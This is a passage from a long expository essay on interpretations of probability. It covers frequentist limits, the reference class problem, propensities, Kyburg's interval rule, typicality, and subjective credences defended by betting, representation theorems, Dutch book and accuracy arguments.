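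A limit avoids these difficulties, because a coin can have a limiting frequency of 1/2 even if nine of its first ten tosses land heads. But any finite run of initial tosses is compatible with any limit. If a coin lands heads a million times and then tails forever, the frequency of heads is 0.001 after a billion tosses and keeps falling towards 0. The limiting version therefore has trouble meeting Salmon's requirement of ascertainability, that people can in principle find out what the probabilities are. Reichenbach responded with a rule of induction: if m of the first n trials had the attribute, infer that the limit is m/n. The cee-lo player would infer 1/200. The rule is sensible, but the inference is not deductive, and the limit may be something else.

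The limit also depends on the order of the results. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the share of even numbers approaches 1/2. If we reorder the numbers as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, with an even number in every fourth place, every whole number still appears exactly once, but the share of even numbers approaches 1/4. Similarly, if an endless series of coin tosses contains infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails, we can reorder it so that the share of heads approaches any limit from 0 to 1. More than one order can seem natural. If somebody tosses the coin on a train that moves back and forth along an east-west track, we could order the tosses by time or from west to east, and the two orders may give different limits.

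Limiting frequencies can also break countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities in an infinite list of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. In the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on, each number occurs only once, so its limiting frequency is 0, and these zeros add up to 0. But every term is a whole number, so the limiting frequency of whole numbers is 1.

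The most obvious objection is that infinite sequences of tosses don't exist. Von Mises replied that infinite straight lines don't exist either, yet geometry needs them. Bruno de Finetti, who defended the subjective interpretation, thought the comparison failed. Geometry and mechanics make exact predictions, and mismatches come from applying them to imperfect objects, whereas probability theory itself allows even a perfectly fair coin to produce any frequency of heads. Hubert, though a frequentist, thinks de Finetti was right about this.

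Hájek has a related objection to the word "would". Suppose somebody tosses a coin once, gets heads, and never tosses it again. To know its limiting frequency, we have to know how infinitely many further tosses would have gone. Hájek asks how even the second toss would have gone. If tossing is a matter of chance, neither "heads" nor "tails" is the right answer, and there is no fact about how the second toss would have gone, let alone the whole series.

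### One person's probability of death

The cee-lo player wants to know about the next round, and a patient wants to know about one operation. Frequencies belong to series of events, so it is unclear how they can give a probability to a single case. Von Mises argued that they can't. The figure of 0.011 was a property of the group of insured men, not of any individual in it. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us", even if we know that person's health and circumstances in detail.

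Von Mises defended this as ordinary scientific practice. An actor who recites a part does work in the everyday sense, but physicists do not try to calculate that work, and nobody thinks their definition is worse for it. In the same way, von Mises refused to give a probability to winning a battle, and in his 1940 address he refused to say how probable it is that Napoleon was a historical person rather than a solar myth.

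The comparison with physics works for Napoleon, since few people have to act on that question, but it is less convincing for the insured man. At forty, he may have to decide whether a policy is worth its price, which is based on a frequency that supposedly has no bearing on him in particular. Salmon's test of applicability requires a probability that can guide such decisions. Von Mises's refusal also covers more than he admitted. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, collectives are infinite, so by his definition "probability of death" has no meaning for a million people either.

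Reichenbach was more accommodating and proposed transferring the frequency in the series to the individual case as a "fictitious" probability. A bettor can then use 1/216 for the next round. Hubert objects that it is unclear what the transferred number means as a fact about the physical world. The proposal is also difficult to apply in practice because the same case belongs to many series.

### The reference class problem

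Venn considered the probability that John Smith, a man aged fifty, will live to sixty-one. We could look up what proportion of fifty-year-old men live that long, but Smith may also be a smoker, a regular runner and a resident of a particular town, and the frequency is different in each group. Hájek uses his own chance of living to eighty, as a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname. Frequentists can give him one probability as a man and another as a non-smoking man, but no single probability that he will live to eighty.

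The narrowest group that contains John Smith contains only him, so choosing the narrowest group takes us back to the coin tossed once. We could instead look for a group in which every subgroup has the same frequency as the whole. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) notes that nobody can verify this with finite data and computation, because it must hold for every possible way of dividing the data. Von Mises's randomness condition has the same drawback, since it also covers an unlimited number of selections. The problem of choosing a group arises whenever a hospital or a court gives one person a risk score.

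Frequentists themselves raised the problem as a reason to be careful about single cases, and it later became a standard objection to frequentism. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the objection is unfair because every interpretation that gives real guidance faces a version of it. On the classical interpretation, the probability that a cube has a short edge depends on whether we classify cubes by length, area or volume. Carnap's logical probabilities depend on the language we use to describe the evidence. If a probability is a tendency of an experimental arrangement, its value depends on which features of the arrangement we include. People who believe that their confidence should match the known frequencies have to decide which frequencies to match.

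Some theories avoid the reference class problem. De Finetti's radical subjectivism does, because it lets people hold any coherent set of opinions. Hájek calls these "no-theory theories", since they say too little about what probabilities are or how they should guide anybody. He thinks we can hope to answer whether there is a fact about the correct probability, but that the question of how a person with limited information could know which reference class to use will remain.

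Hájek's argument shows that changing interpretations won't remove the reference class problem. It does not restore the appeal of frequencies, which were supposed to be facts that don't depend on anyone's choices. The frequency within a given class is such a fact, but someone still has to choose the class.

### Propensities

One way to give a single toss an objective probability is the propensity interpretation, which treats probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain result, not as a feature of the record of tosses. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", a property comparable to a person's habit, which would show its full effect only in an endless series of throws. Karl Popper developed the idea from 1957 on because physicists give probabilities to single events, such as the decay of a particular radium atom within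 1,600 years. He located the tendency in the whole arrangement for throwing the die, not in the die alone.

The two kinds of propensity theory differ on what a probability of 1/6 measures. On a long-run theory, such as Popper's early one, a fair die has a very strong tendency to land on three in about a sixth of a long series of throws. On a single-case theory, such as that of the philosopher Ronald Giere, the die has a weak tendency to land on three on this throw, and 1/6 is the strength of that tendency. Only single-case theories apply directly to the coin tossed once and then destroyed, but unlike long-run theories, they don't explain why probabilities should match frequencies.

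Critics complain that the word "propensity" explains very little. In Molière's play, a doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Saying that a coin lands heads half the time because it has a propensity to do so looks similar. Giere compared propensities to electric charge. Christopher Hitchcock replies that physicists discovered by experiment that charge comes in two kinds and that like charges repel, but it is hard to imagine an experiment that would show whether propensities add up to 1.

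Paul Humphreys raised a more technical objection in 1985. Suppose that 1% of patients have an illness, that 90% of the sick test positive, and that 5% of the healthy do too. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a patient who tests positive is sick is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 0.15. Sick patients may well have a tendency to test positive, but it makes no sense to say that a positive result has a 15% tendency to have come from a sick patient, because the illness came first. Causes have tendencies to produce their effects and not the reverse, yet the probability calculus allows conditional probabilities in both directions. If this is right, propensities don't obey the standard calculus, and a propensity theory fails the test of admissibility. Some defenders have accepted this and written a separate causal calculus, and others have turned to axioms that do not require every conditional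 probability to be reversible.

Propensity theorists also have to say which conditions count as part of the set-up. The philosopher David Miller counts the complete situation of the universe at the time. But nobody could ever know that situation. And if the laws of physics are deterministic, it settles every coin toss, so the propensity is 0 or 1 again.

### Kyburg's rule

Kyburg (2013), in *Objective Probability*, keeps frequencies and gives a rule for choosing among them. He rejects the division between repeatable and unique events because every event is unique and also belongs to some kind. Nobody can repeat a toss made at a particular time and place. Somebody who has known Kyburg's friend Sam for years has a rough idea of how often Sam goes to the cinema on weeknights, so there is a frequency relevant to whether Sam will be at home tonight, even though that sounds like a matter of personal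 opinion.

The rule is to list every class to which the individual is known to belong and for which we have a frequency. When two classes give different frequencies, keep the one that lies inside the other. If neither lies inside the other, drop both. Here it is with invented figures for John Smith:

| Class | Share who live to 61 |
|---|---|
| Men aged 50 | 93% |
| Men aged 50 who smoke | 85% |
| Men aged 50 who run | 97% |

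If we know only that Smith is a man of fifty who smokes, the probability is 85%, because smokers lie inside the wider class. If we learn that he also runs, the rule gives no answer, because neither smokers nor runners lie wholly inside the other class. We can't use the figure for all men either, because the figures for smokers and runners both differ from it.

Kyburg's remedy is to allow approximate frequencies, written as intervals. Two intervals conflict only if neither contains the other. Suppose a small study of men who both smoke and run puts their survival between 80% and 96%, while larger studies give 83% to 87% for smokers and 95% to 98% for runners. Smoking runners belong to both larger groups, so Smith's probability is the interval from 80% to 96%. If there is no study of smoking runners, we know only that the share lies between 0 and 100%, so Smith's probability is that whole interval.

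Every statement therefore has a probability, and none depends on taste, because two people with the same information must reach the same interval. But these probabilities are no longer frequencies in the world, because they change with what people know. Kyburg accepts this and calls them objective in the way that logic is objective. The probabilities can also be imprecise. An insurer can do business with a figure of 85%, but an interval from 0 to 100% doesn't help with any decision.

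### Typicality

Hubert agrees that the older versions of frequentism fail, and blames their founders for starting with observed frequencies. He starts instead with physics. If the laws are deterministic, as in Newton's mechanics, the initial state of the universe fixes every coin toss. Physicists can describe each possible initial state as a point in an enormous space and measure the size of regions of that space. Behaviour is typical if almost all initial states lead to it. Physicists who follow Ludwig Boltzmann explain in the same way why ice cubes melt in warm rooms and never reassemble, since only a tiny region of states would lead to the reverse.

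The law of large numbers then links typicality to frequencies. Let λ be the measure of size, with the whole space having size 1, and consider N tosses. If the tosses are uncorrelated and p is their average value (with tails counted as 1 and heads as 0), then for any margin ε, however small,

λ(the frequency of tails lies within ε of p) → 1 as N grows.

In almost all possible universes, a long enough series of tosses has a frequency close to p. Hubert defines the probability as this p, provided that the process can in principle be repeated forever.

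This lets him answer several of the objections. Physical theory predicts the limit, so nobody has to guess it from a finite record. There is a fact about how the second toss would have gone, because the laws and the initial state determine it. The natural order of the tosses is their order in time, and relativity doesn't disturb that order when one person makes all the tosses. Universes in which a fair coin lands heads forever are possible but atypical.

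In the 1940 address, von Mises had already objected that calling a limit "almost certain" requires first choosing a measure, which we can do in innumerable ways. If we write 1 for a six and 0 for any other face, the most common measure on sequences of zeros and ones implies that almost all of them contain ones half the time, which is wrong for a die. Hubert answers that physics supplies the measure, and that the same regions are negligible under a whole family of measures. He adds that the measure is not a probability in disguise, because it need only separate very large regions from very small ones. But his derivation seems to need more, because the average p and the absence of correlation both depend on exact sizes, such as whether a region has size 1/2 or 3/4.

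Hubert acknowledges other limitations of his account. It relies on a fundamental theory that physicists do not yet have, and he has worked it out only for deterministic theories. Even with such a theory, nobody could calculate the frequency of deaths among smokers from the motion of particles, so in practice people would still rely on incomplete records and arguments from symmetry. Hubert's account, like von Mises's, also excludes single cases. He thinks a probability for one toss, or for one man's survival, makes sense only as somebody's degree of belief.

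## The subjective interpretation: degrees of belief and coherence

On the subjective interpretation, every probability is somebody's degree of belief, whether it concerns one coin toss or a million. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan wrote in 1847 that by degree of probability "we really mean, or ought to mean, degree of belief". A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone who is 70% sure they switched off the gas has a credence of 0.7 that they did.

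Different people have different credences, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as many subjective interpretations as there are suitable believers. Psychologists have found that people often hold credences that break the rules of probability, and if everybody's credences counted, the interpretation would fail Salmon's test of admissibility. Subjectivists therefore require coherence, which is agreement with those rules. They need a way to put numbers on confidence and a reason to think that a person whose numbers break the rules has made a mistake.

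### Measuring a credence with bets

De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event E as the rate p at which that person would exchange a sum S, payable only if E happens, for the certain sum pS. For example, a person who regards 40 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow has a credence of 0.4 in rain.

De Finetti allowed S to be negative, so the person must be as ready to sell the ticket as to buy it. Someone who misstates their price may have to buy the ticket for more than they think it is worth, or sell it for less. The physicist D'Agostini (2000), defending the subjective view in *Role and Meaning of Subjective Probability*, argues that this forces people to be honest about what they believe.

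De Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage also had a method that needs no opponent, which the philosopher Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, explains. A miser receives a dollar for stating a number x for rain, and later repays part of it. The penalty is (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and x² dollars if it doesn't. A miser with a credence of 0.4 in rain expects to lose

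0.4 × (1 − x)² + 0.6 × x².

The expected penalty is 28 cents at x = 0.2, 24 cents at x = 0.4 and 25 cents at x = 0.5, and it is lowest at exactly 0.4. Whatever the miser's credence, stating it gives the lowest expected penalty. A way of scoring forecasts that has this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Not every natural penalty is proper. If the miser has credence 0.4 in rain, states the number x, and repays its distance from the truth (1 − x if it rains and x if it doesn't), the expected loss is 0.4 + 0.2x, so the best number to state is 0. Joyce concludes that de Finetti was wrong to define a credence as the reported number, because we can always ask why we should use this rule rather than another. Similarly, we can't define temperature as whatever thermometers measure unless we already know that thermometers agree and that they track something. The squared penalty reveals credences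 only if the miser is trying to minimise expected losses.

Betting has more obvious drawbacks as a way to measure credence. A person may refuse to bet, or may pay at most 30 cents for the ticket but sell it for no less than 50, in which case they may have no exact credence. Joyce calls the assumption of an exact credence in every proposition a useful fiction. A bettor may quote a false price to exploit someone else's mistakes. The bet can also change the credence it is supposed to measure, since a large enough stake on "I will sleep well tonight" may keep the bettor awake. Some prizes are worthless to the winner, as in a bet that a man in Britain placed before the solar eclipse of August 1999, which would have paid a million pounds if the world ended.

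Money causes a separate problem, because its value to a person is not proportional to the amount. Somebody with 60 cents who needs $1 for the last bus home may spend it all on the rain ticket, even with a credence of only 0.4 in rain. De Finetti suggested keeping the prizes small, but Ramsey had pointed out that people may not bother about trifles. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach identify a credence with the price a person regards as fair, whether or not they would ever bet. This solves the problems of the refusals and the sleepless night, but the bus passenger remains a problem unless we can measure prizes by their utility, meaning how much the person wants them.

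### From preferences to credences

Ramsey showed how to get utilities and credences from a person's preferences alone, without assuming a number for either.

He began with a proposition that the person does not care about for its own sake, such as the result of a coin toss. Suppose the person would rather go to a concert than a cookery class. We offer a choice between two gambles. The first gives the concert on heads and the class on tails, and the second gives the reverse. A person who thought heads more likely would prefer the first gamble, and a person who thought tails more likely would prefer the second. Someone who is indifferent between them therefore has a credence of 1/2 in heads.

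We can then use the coin to measure utility. We pick two outcomes and give the worse one the value 0 and the better one the value 8. Any other two numbers would do, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers to the freezing and boiling points of water. An outcome that the person likes exactly as much as a coin toss between those two has the value 4. An outcome as good as a toss between 0 and 4 has the value 2, and we can find other values in the same way.

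Suppose this procedure gives the cookery class a value of 1, a museum visit 3 and the concert 6. All three take place indoors, so the weather makes no difference to how good they are. The person now turns out to be indifferent between the museum for certain and a gamble that gives the concert if it rains tomorrow and the class if it doesn't. The gamble must then have an expected utility of 3. Writing A for the certain outcome, B for the outcome if X is true and C for the outcome if X is false, we get

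P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)) = (3 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.4.

The choice of starting numbers does not affect the ratio. If we had used 100 and 116 instead of 0 and 8, the three values would have been 102, 106 and 112, and the ratio would still be 4/10. Ramsey showed that credences obtained this way obey the rules of probability, provided that the person has enough preferences and they meet certain consistency conditions.

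Savage proved a more general result in 1954. He treated an option as a list of what happens in each possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, means staying dry if it rains and carrying it for nothing if it doesn't. The person must rank all such options in a single order from best to worst, with ties allowed. If two options have the same results when it doesn't rain, the choice between them must depend only on their results when it does. There are a few further conditions, such as that the states can be divided finely enough. Savage proved that anybody whose preferences meet the conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero point and unit. Philosophers call such a result a representation theorem, and many use it to argue that a rational person's credences obey the rules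 of probability.

The argument assumes that a person who has credences also has preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on interpretations of probability describes an idealised Zen Buddhist monk who forms beliefs about the world but wants nothing. Because he is indifferent between all outcomes, they all have the same utility, and Ramsey's formula gives 0 divided by 0. Yet he may be quite sure that the sun will rise. Defenders reply that such a monk is harder to imagine than he seems, because even he would prefer truth to falsehood. If so, that one preference still falls far short of the complete ranking that Savage needs.

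Another objection, which Lyle Zynda pressed in 2000, is that the probability function may be only one of several descriptions of the person. Suppose that someone's choices fit degrees of belief of 0.4 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, together with the rule of maximising expected utility. They fit equally well with degrees of belief of 0.16 and 0.36, which don't add up to 1, together with a rule that uses the square root of each number as a weight. The first description is simpler, and theorists have good reason to use it. But it doesn't follow that the person's confidence itself has the structure of a probability, or that a person whose confidence lacked that structure would be irrational.

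### The Dutch book argument

Ramsey and de Finetti also arrived at a more direct argument for coherence, based on Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each priced at someone's own credences, that makes that person lose whatever happens. Roberto Torretti notes in his introduction to *Sobre el significado subjetivo de la probabilidad*, his Spanish translation of an essay by de Finetti, that the two men reached the argument independently, shortly before 1930.

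Suppose a person has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.4 that it won't. That person considers 40 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't, and so will sell both for 80 cents. Exactly one ticket will win, so the seller pays out $1 and loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. With credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the same person would buy both tickets for $1.20 and again lose 20 cents.

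Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, breaks the argument into four premises:

1. A person's credences match that person's betting prices.
2. If a set of betting prices violates the rules of probability, there is a Dutch book made up of bets at those prices.
3. If there is such a Dutch book, the person is open to a loss whatever happens.
4. A person who is open to such a loss is irrational.

It follows that anybody whose credences violate the rules of probability is irrational.

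The second premise is the Dutch book theorem, which we can prove one rule at a time. Someone who violates non-negativity by pricing a ticket at minus 10 cents will pay 10 cents to be rid of it, and can only lose more if it wins. Normalisation requires a price of $1 for a ticket that must win. Someone who prices it at 90 cents will sell a certain dollar for 90 cents, and someone who prices it at $1.10 will buy a certain dollar for $1.10. A person violates additivity if they have credences of 0.2 that a die will show one, 0.2 that it will show two, and 0.3 that it will show one or two. They will buy the first two tickets for 40 cents and sell the third for 30, and they lose 10 cents however the die lands. If it shows one or two, they win a dollar on one of the tickets they bought and owe a dollar on the one they sold. If it shows anything else, no ticket pays.

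The rule for conditional probability needs a bet that the two sides call off if the condition fails. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.5 that tomorrow will be windy and 0.2 that it will be both windy and rainy. The probability of rain given wind should be 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, but the person puts it at 0.6. The person therefore buys a conditional ticket for 60 cents, which pays $1 if there is wind and rain, pays nothing if there is wind without rain, and gives the 60 cents back if there is no wind. The person also sells a $1 ticket on wind and rain for 20 cents, and sells for 30 cents a ticket that pays 60 cents if there is no wind. These are the person's gains and losses in cents:

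| Tomorrow's weather | Conditional ticket | Wind-and-rain ticket | No-wind ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and rain | +40 | −80 | +30 | −10 |
| Wind, no rain | −60 | +20 | +30 | −10 |
| No wind | 0 | +20 | −30 | −10 |

The theorem alone doesn't give anybody a reason to be coherent, because coherent people might be open to Dutch books too. Hájek compares it to the fact that people who break a certain rule will eventually die, which is no reason to follow the rule if those who follow it also die. The argument also needs the converse theorem, that there is no Dutch book against a set of betting prices that obeys the rules of probability. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved this independently in 1955. In outline, every bet at a fair price has an expected gain of zero by the person's own coherent credences, so any finite set of such bets does too. If the set lost money in every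 possible case, its expected gain would have to be negative, because it is a weighted average of the gains in those cases.

De Finetti rejected countable additivity because he thought a reasonable person could be equally confident in every ticket of an infinite lottery. That person would have to give each ticket a credence of 0 while being certain that one of them will win. A bookie could exploit this only by getting the person to give away infinitely many tickets. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that accepting infinitely many good offers can be a bad idea without any irrationality. In their example, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve will be expelled from the Garden if, and only if, she eats infinitely many of them. Each piece is therefore worth eating, whatever else she eats.

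### Objections to the premises

The bus passenger and the insomniac count against the first premise, because their betting prices differ from their credences. Measuring the prizes in utility helps, but we usually define utility through a representation theorem like Ramsey's. Hájek notes that if we accept such a theorem, we already have an argument for coherence and hardly need the Dutch book.

The third premise assumes that somebody is there to place the bets. Most places have no such bookie, and anyone who meets one can decline. Hájek observes that only people who go to Venice risk dying there, but nobody should cancel a trip for that reason. The bookie need not be clever, since even a well-meaning fool could sell the wrong tickets by accident, but this doesn't rescue the premise because the person can still refuse to trade.

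The same premise relies on adding up prices. We found the 20-cent loss by assuming that a person who will sell each ticket for 40 cents will sell both for 80. This assumption, called the package principle, sometimes fails. Two tickets that each pay half a bus fare may be worth little separately but a lot together. Hájek also imagines being confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates his betting on politics, so betting on Labour would make him less confident of winning a bet on her mood.

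The fourth premise links losing money to being irrational, and David Christensen uses an example to show the gap between them. If a Bayesian police force tortured everybody whose credences violated the rules of probability, violating them would be unwise, but that wouldn't show that anything was wrong with the beliefs. Losing 20 cents is also unwise, and it doesn't obviously tell us any more about the beliefs than the torture does. A certain loss isn't always the worse choice either, since losing a penny for certain is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

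Many defenders therefore do not take the money literally. Ramsey mentioned the certain loss only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, and scholars dispute what he meant it to show. He wrote that an incoherent person's choices would depend on how the options were presented, which he thought absurd. The rain ticket and the no-rain ticket together are as good as a dollar bill, but the person with credences of 0.4 and 0.4 values the two tickets at 80 cents and the bill at 100. Brian Skyrms calls the Dutch book a dramatic device for exposing this kind of inconsistency. Joyce agrees that the inconsistency exists but locates it in the person's preferences, and he thinks the argument still hasn't shown what is wrong with the beliefs.

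### The accuracy argument

Joyce's own argument relies on accuracy rather than bets. An outright belief that it will rain is either right or wrong, but a credence can be nearer to the truth or further from it. Joyce compares credences with estimates, such as the estimate that a baseball player will get 3.27 hits in the next ten attempts. Hits come in whole numbers, so the estimate cannot be exactly right, but it can be close. A credence is an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who cares about the truth wants their credences to be as close as possible to the truth values.

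We can measure inaccuracy by squaring the distance between each credence and the truth value and adding up the squares. For the person with credences of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, the total if it rains is (1 − 0.4)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The total is the same if it doesn't rain. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. The person could therefore have known, without any information about the weather, that credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would be more accurate.

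The result follows from geometry. If we plot the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other, the truth is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent credences form the straight line between these points. The point (0.4, 0.4) lies off this line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from (0.4, 0.4) to either end of the line is the squared distance to (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.02, plus the squared distance from there to the end, which is 0.50. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) therefore reduces the squared distance to the truth by 0.02, whether or not it rains. For any credences p in rain and q in no rain, the nearest point on the line gives rain a credence of (p + 1 − q)/2. Joyce's example is a person with credences of 0.6 and 0.2, who would be closer to the truth with 0.7 and 0.3 in either case.

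The converse holds here too. No set of credences beats 0.5 and 0.5 both when it rains and when it doesn't. Credences of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, score 0.02 if it rains but 1.62 if it doesn't. The cee-lo player who is 99.9% sure of winning and 0.1% sure of not winning is also coherent, so neither argument shows a flaw in that player's credences. Whether they are flawed in some other way depends on how people should learn from evidence.

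Joyce did not want the argument to rest on squared distances alone, so he set six conditions for any reasonable measure of inaccuracy:

1. Structure: inaccuracy is never negative, changes smoothly with the credences, and grows without limit as they move away from the truth values.
2. Extensionality: it depends only on the credences and on which propositions are true.
3. Dominance: moving one credence closer to the truth value, and leaving the others alone, always reduces it.
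4. Normality: credences that are equally far from the truth values, proposition by proposition, are equally inaccurate.
5. Weak Convexity: if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate.
6. Symmetry: if two sets are equally inaccurate, a mixture that leans towards one of them is as inaccurate as a mixture that leans equally far towards the other.

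He proved that, on any measure that meets these conditions, for every incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is more accurate however the world turns out.

The third condition rules out calibration as a measure of accuracy. Someone is calibrated when their stated probabilities match frequencies, so that 70% of the propositions they give 0.7 are true. Suppose that two of four propositions are true. Someone who gives all four a credence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives the true ones 1 and the false ones 0.1 and 0 is slightly miscalibrated, because a tenth of the propositions given 0.1 should be true and none are. Yet each of the second person's credences is closer to the truth.

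Maher objects in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of Joyce's six conditions are implausible and that the argument fails without them. The argument does depend heavily on how inaccuracy is measured. If we add up the distances without squaring them, credences of 0.4 and 0.4 have an inaccuracy of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and so do credences of 0.5 and 0.5, so coherence doesn't reduce inaccuracy here. Weak Convexity excludes this measure because it requires the halfway credences of 0.45 and 0.45 to be less inaccurate, and their inaccuracy is also 1. Anyone who sees nothing wrong with unsquared distances has no reason to accept the condition.

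More recent versions of the argument assume instead that the measure is continuous and is a proper scoring rule, meaning that each coherent set of credences gives itself a better expected score than any other set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), which Richard Pettigrew revised in 2023, reports a theorem for all such measures. For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better whatever happens, and no coherent set is beaten in this way. The theorem covers a logarithmic score as well as the squared one. If the penalty is −log p for a credence of p in a truth and −log(1 − p) for a credence of p in a falsehood (with natural logarithms), then credences of 0.4 in a claim and 0.4 in its negation have a total penalty of 1.43 whether or not the claim is true, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 1.39. Plain distance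 isn't proper, so the theorem doesn't cover it. We still need a reason to demand a proper measure. Joyce argued in 2009 that on an improper one, some coherent credences would give an alternative an expected score at least as good as their own, although there is always some evidence to which those credences are the only rational response. Hájek has criticised this argument too. Its premise that coherent credences can always be the right ones to have may favour coherence more than a neutral judge would like.

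Even with an agreed measure of accuracy, there may be reasons to stay incoherent. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine somebody who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, but has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Moving to 0.55 and 0.45 would reduce the total squared error however the coin landed, but the credence in heads would no longer match the evidence. Moving to 0.7 and 0.3 would match the evidence, but would increase the error from 0.65 to 0.98 if the coin landed tails. Every set of credences that is certain to do better changes the credence in heads from 0.7. The obvious reply is that knowing the chance of heads is also knowing the chance of tails, so the credence of 0.6 in tails never fitted the evidence.

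In another example, a mind-reader controls whether a proposition is true. If a person's credences are 0.8 in the proposition and 0.1 in its negation, the mind-reader makes it true. For any other credences, the mind-reader makes the proposition false if the person's credence in it is above 0.5, and true otherwise. The incoherent credences of 0.8 and 0.1 have an inaccuracy of 0.05, while any others have an inaccuracy of at least 0.25. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that the argument for coherence doesn't apply in such cases, where holding a credence changes the facts. It still applies to propositions that credences don't affect, such as those about tomorrow's weather.

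Inaccuracy scores also depend on which propositions a person has opinions about. The person with credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain could cut the inaccuracy from 0.50 to 0.25 by dropping any opinion about "no rain". Averaging the scores instead of adding them removes this advantage, but then a person does best by having an opinion only about a tautology and being certain of it. Jennifer Carr, who began the study of this problem, compares it with the puzzles in ethics about whether a larger population is better than a smaller one. The accuracy argument seems to avoid the problem as long as it compares credences in the same propositions.

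### Certainty about every theorem

Coherence also requires a credence of 1 in any proposition that is true in every possible case and a credence of 0 in any proposition that is false in every possible case. If one proposition follows from another, the credence in the first must be at least as high as the credence in the second. These requirements are easy to meet when the logic is simple. For example, nobody should be more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five.

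The requirements of coherence are impossible to meet in general. A person who notices that 7,921 is odd, does not end in 5 and is not divisible by 3 might reasonably have a credence of 0.3 that it is prime. But 7,921 is 89 × 89, so there is no possible case in which it is prime, and coherence requires a credence of 0. If the person buys a ticket on "7,921 is prime" for 30 cents, they are certain to lose the 30 cents. The accuracy argument leads to the same conclusion, since a credence of 0 is closer to the truth in every possible case. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, because a coherent person would have to be certain of every theorem of logic, including those that nobody has proved.

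Hájek accepts that the Dutch book argument describes an ideal for logically omniscient agents and not for human beings. The ideal can still be useful to people who fall short of it, as the ideal of having no contradictory beliefs is. But people's actual credences don't satisfy the axioms, so subjectivists, who wanted probabilities to be actual degrees of belief, can pass the test of admissibility only by treating probabilities as the credences of an ideal agent.

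A person can reason well and still accept a bet that is certain to lose. In the eighteenth century, it may have been rational to doubt that water is H₂O. Many philosophers think that water could not have been anything else. If so, a bet against it was certain to lose, but the bettor could not have discovered this by reasoning alone. The Dutch book argument therefore has to count only losses that a person could discover that way. In 1967, Ian Hacking went further and proposed a version for people who do not know all the logical facts, which Pettigrew has since developed. If we count a case as possible until the person has ruled it out, a credence of 0.3 that 7,921 is prime is acceptable until the person does the division. This standard is much more realistic but also weaker, because people who have not noticed that two of their opinions conflict no longer count as incoherent.

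### Single cases and settled facts

Credences apply to cases that the frequency interpretation excludes. Von Mises refused to assign a probability to the death of one insured man, or to the proposition that Napoleon was a historical person. A subjectivist only has to ask how confident somebody is. John Smith belongs to many groups with different survival rates, and his doctor may find it hard to decide how confident to be, but can still have a credence that Smith will live to sixty-one.

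A person can also have a credence about an event that has already happened. When a coin has landed under somebody's hand, a person who has not seen it can still have a credence of 1/2 in heads. In defending the subjective view, D'Agostini stresses that it applies to facts that are already determined, and even to facts that other people know. Laplace offered odds of about 10,000 to 1 that his estimate of Saturn's mass was within a hundredth of the true value. Saturn's mass did not vary from trial to trial, so the odds cannot describe how often it falls within that range, but they make sense as a credence of about 0.9999.

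D'Agostini's main example uses six boxes that look alike. Each contains five balls, with no white balls in the first box, one in the second, and so on up to five in the sixth. Somebody picks a box at random, and the probability that a ball drawn from it is white is 1/2. If the ball is white and goes back into the box, the probability that the next ball from the same box is white rises to 11/15, or about 73%, although the contents of the box have not changed. If we kept drawing this way, the share of white balls would settle near 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, depending on the box, and never near 73%. D'Agostini concludes that the 73% describes a state of mind and not a physical property of the box.

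A frequentist can answer that 73% is a frequency in a different series. If people repeated the procedure many times, choosing a new box each time and keeping only the trials in which the first ball was white, the second ball would be white in about 73% of them. This is correct, but the person holding this box wants to know about this box. The frequency in the imagined series is relevant because it is a sensible guide to how confident to be, as a subjectivist would say.

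De Finetti held that the only fact a credence can be right or wrong about is whether the event happens. The philosopher Berkovitz notes that de Finetti rejected the idea that subjective probabilities are guesses about objective ones. On this view, a credence of 0.4 in rain is not an estimate of a hidden quantity in the atmosphere. Two coherent forecasters who give 0.4 and 0.6 differ in how strongly they expect rain, but they do not disagree about an objective probability of rain.

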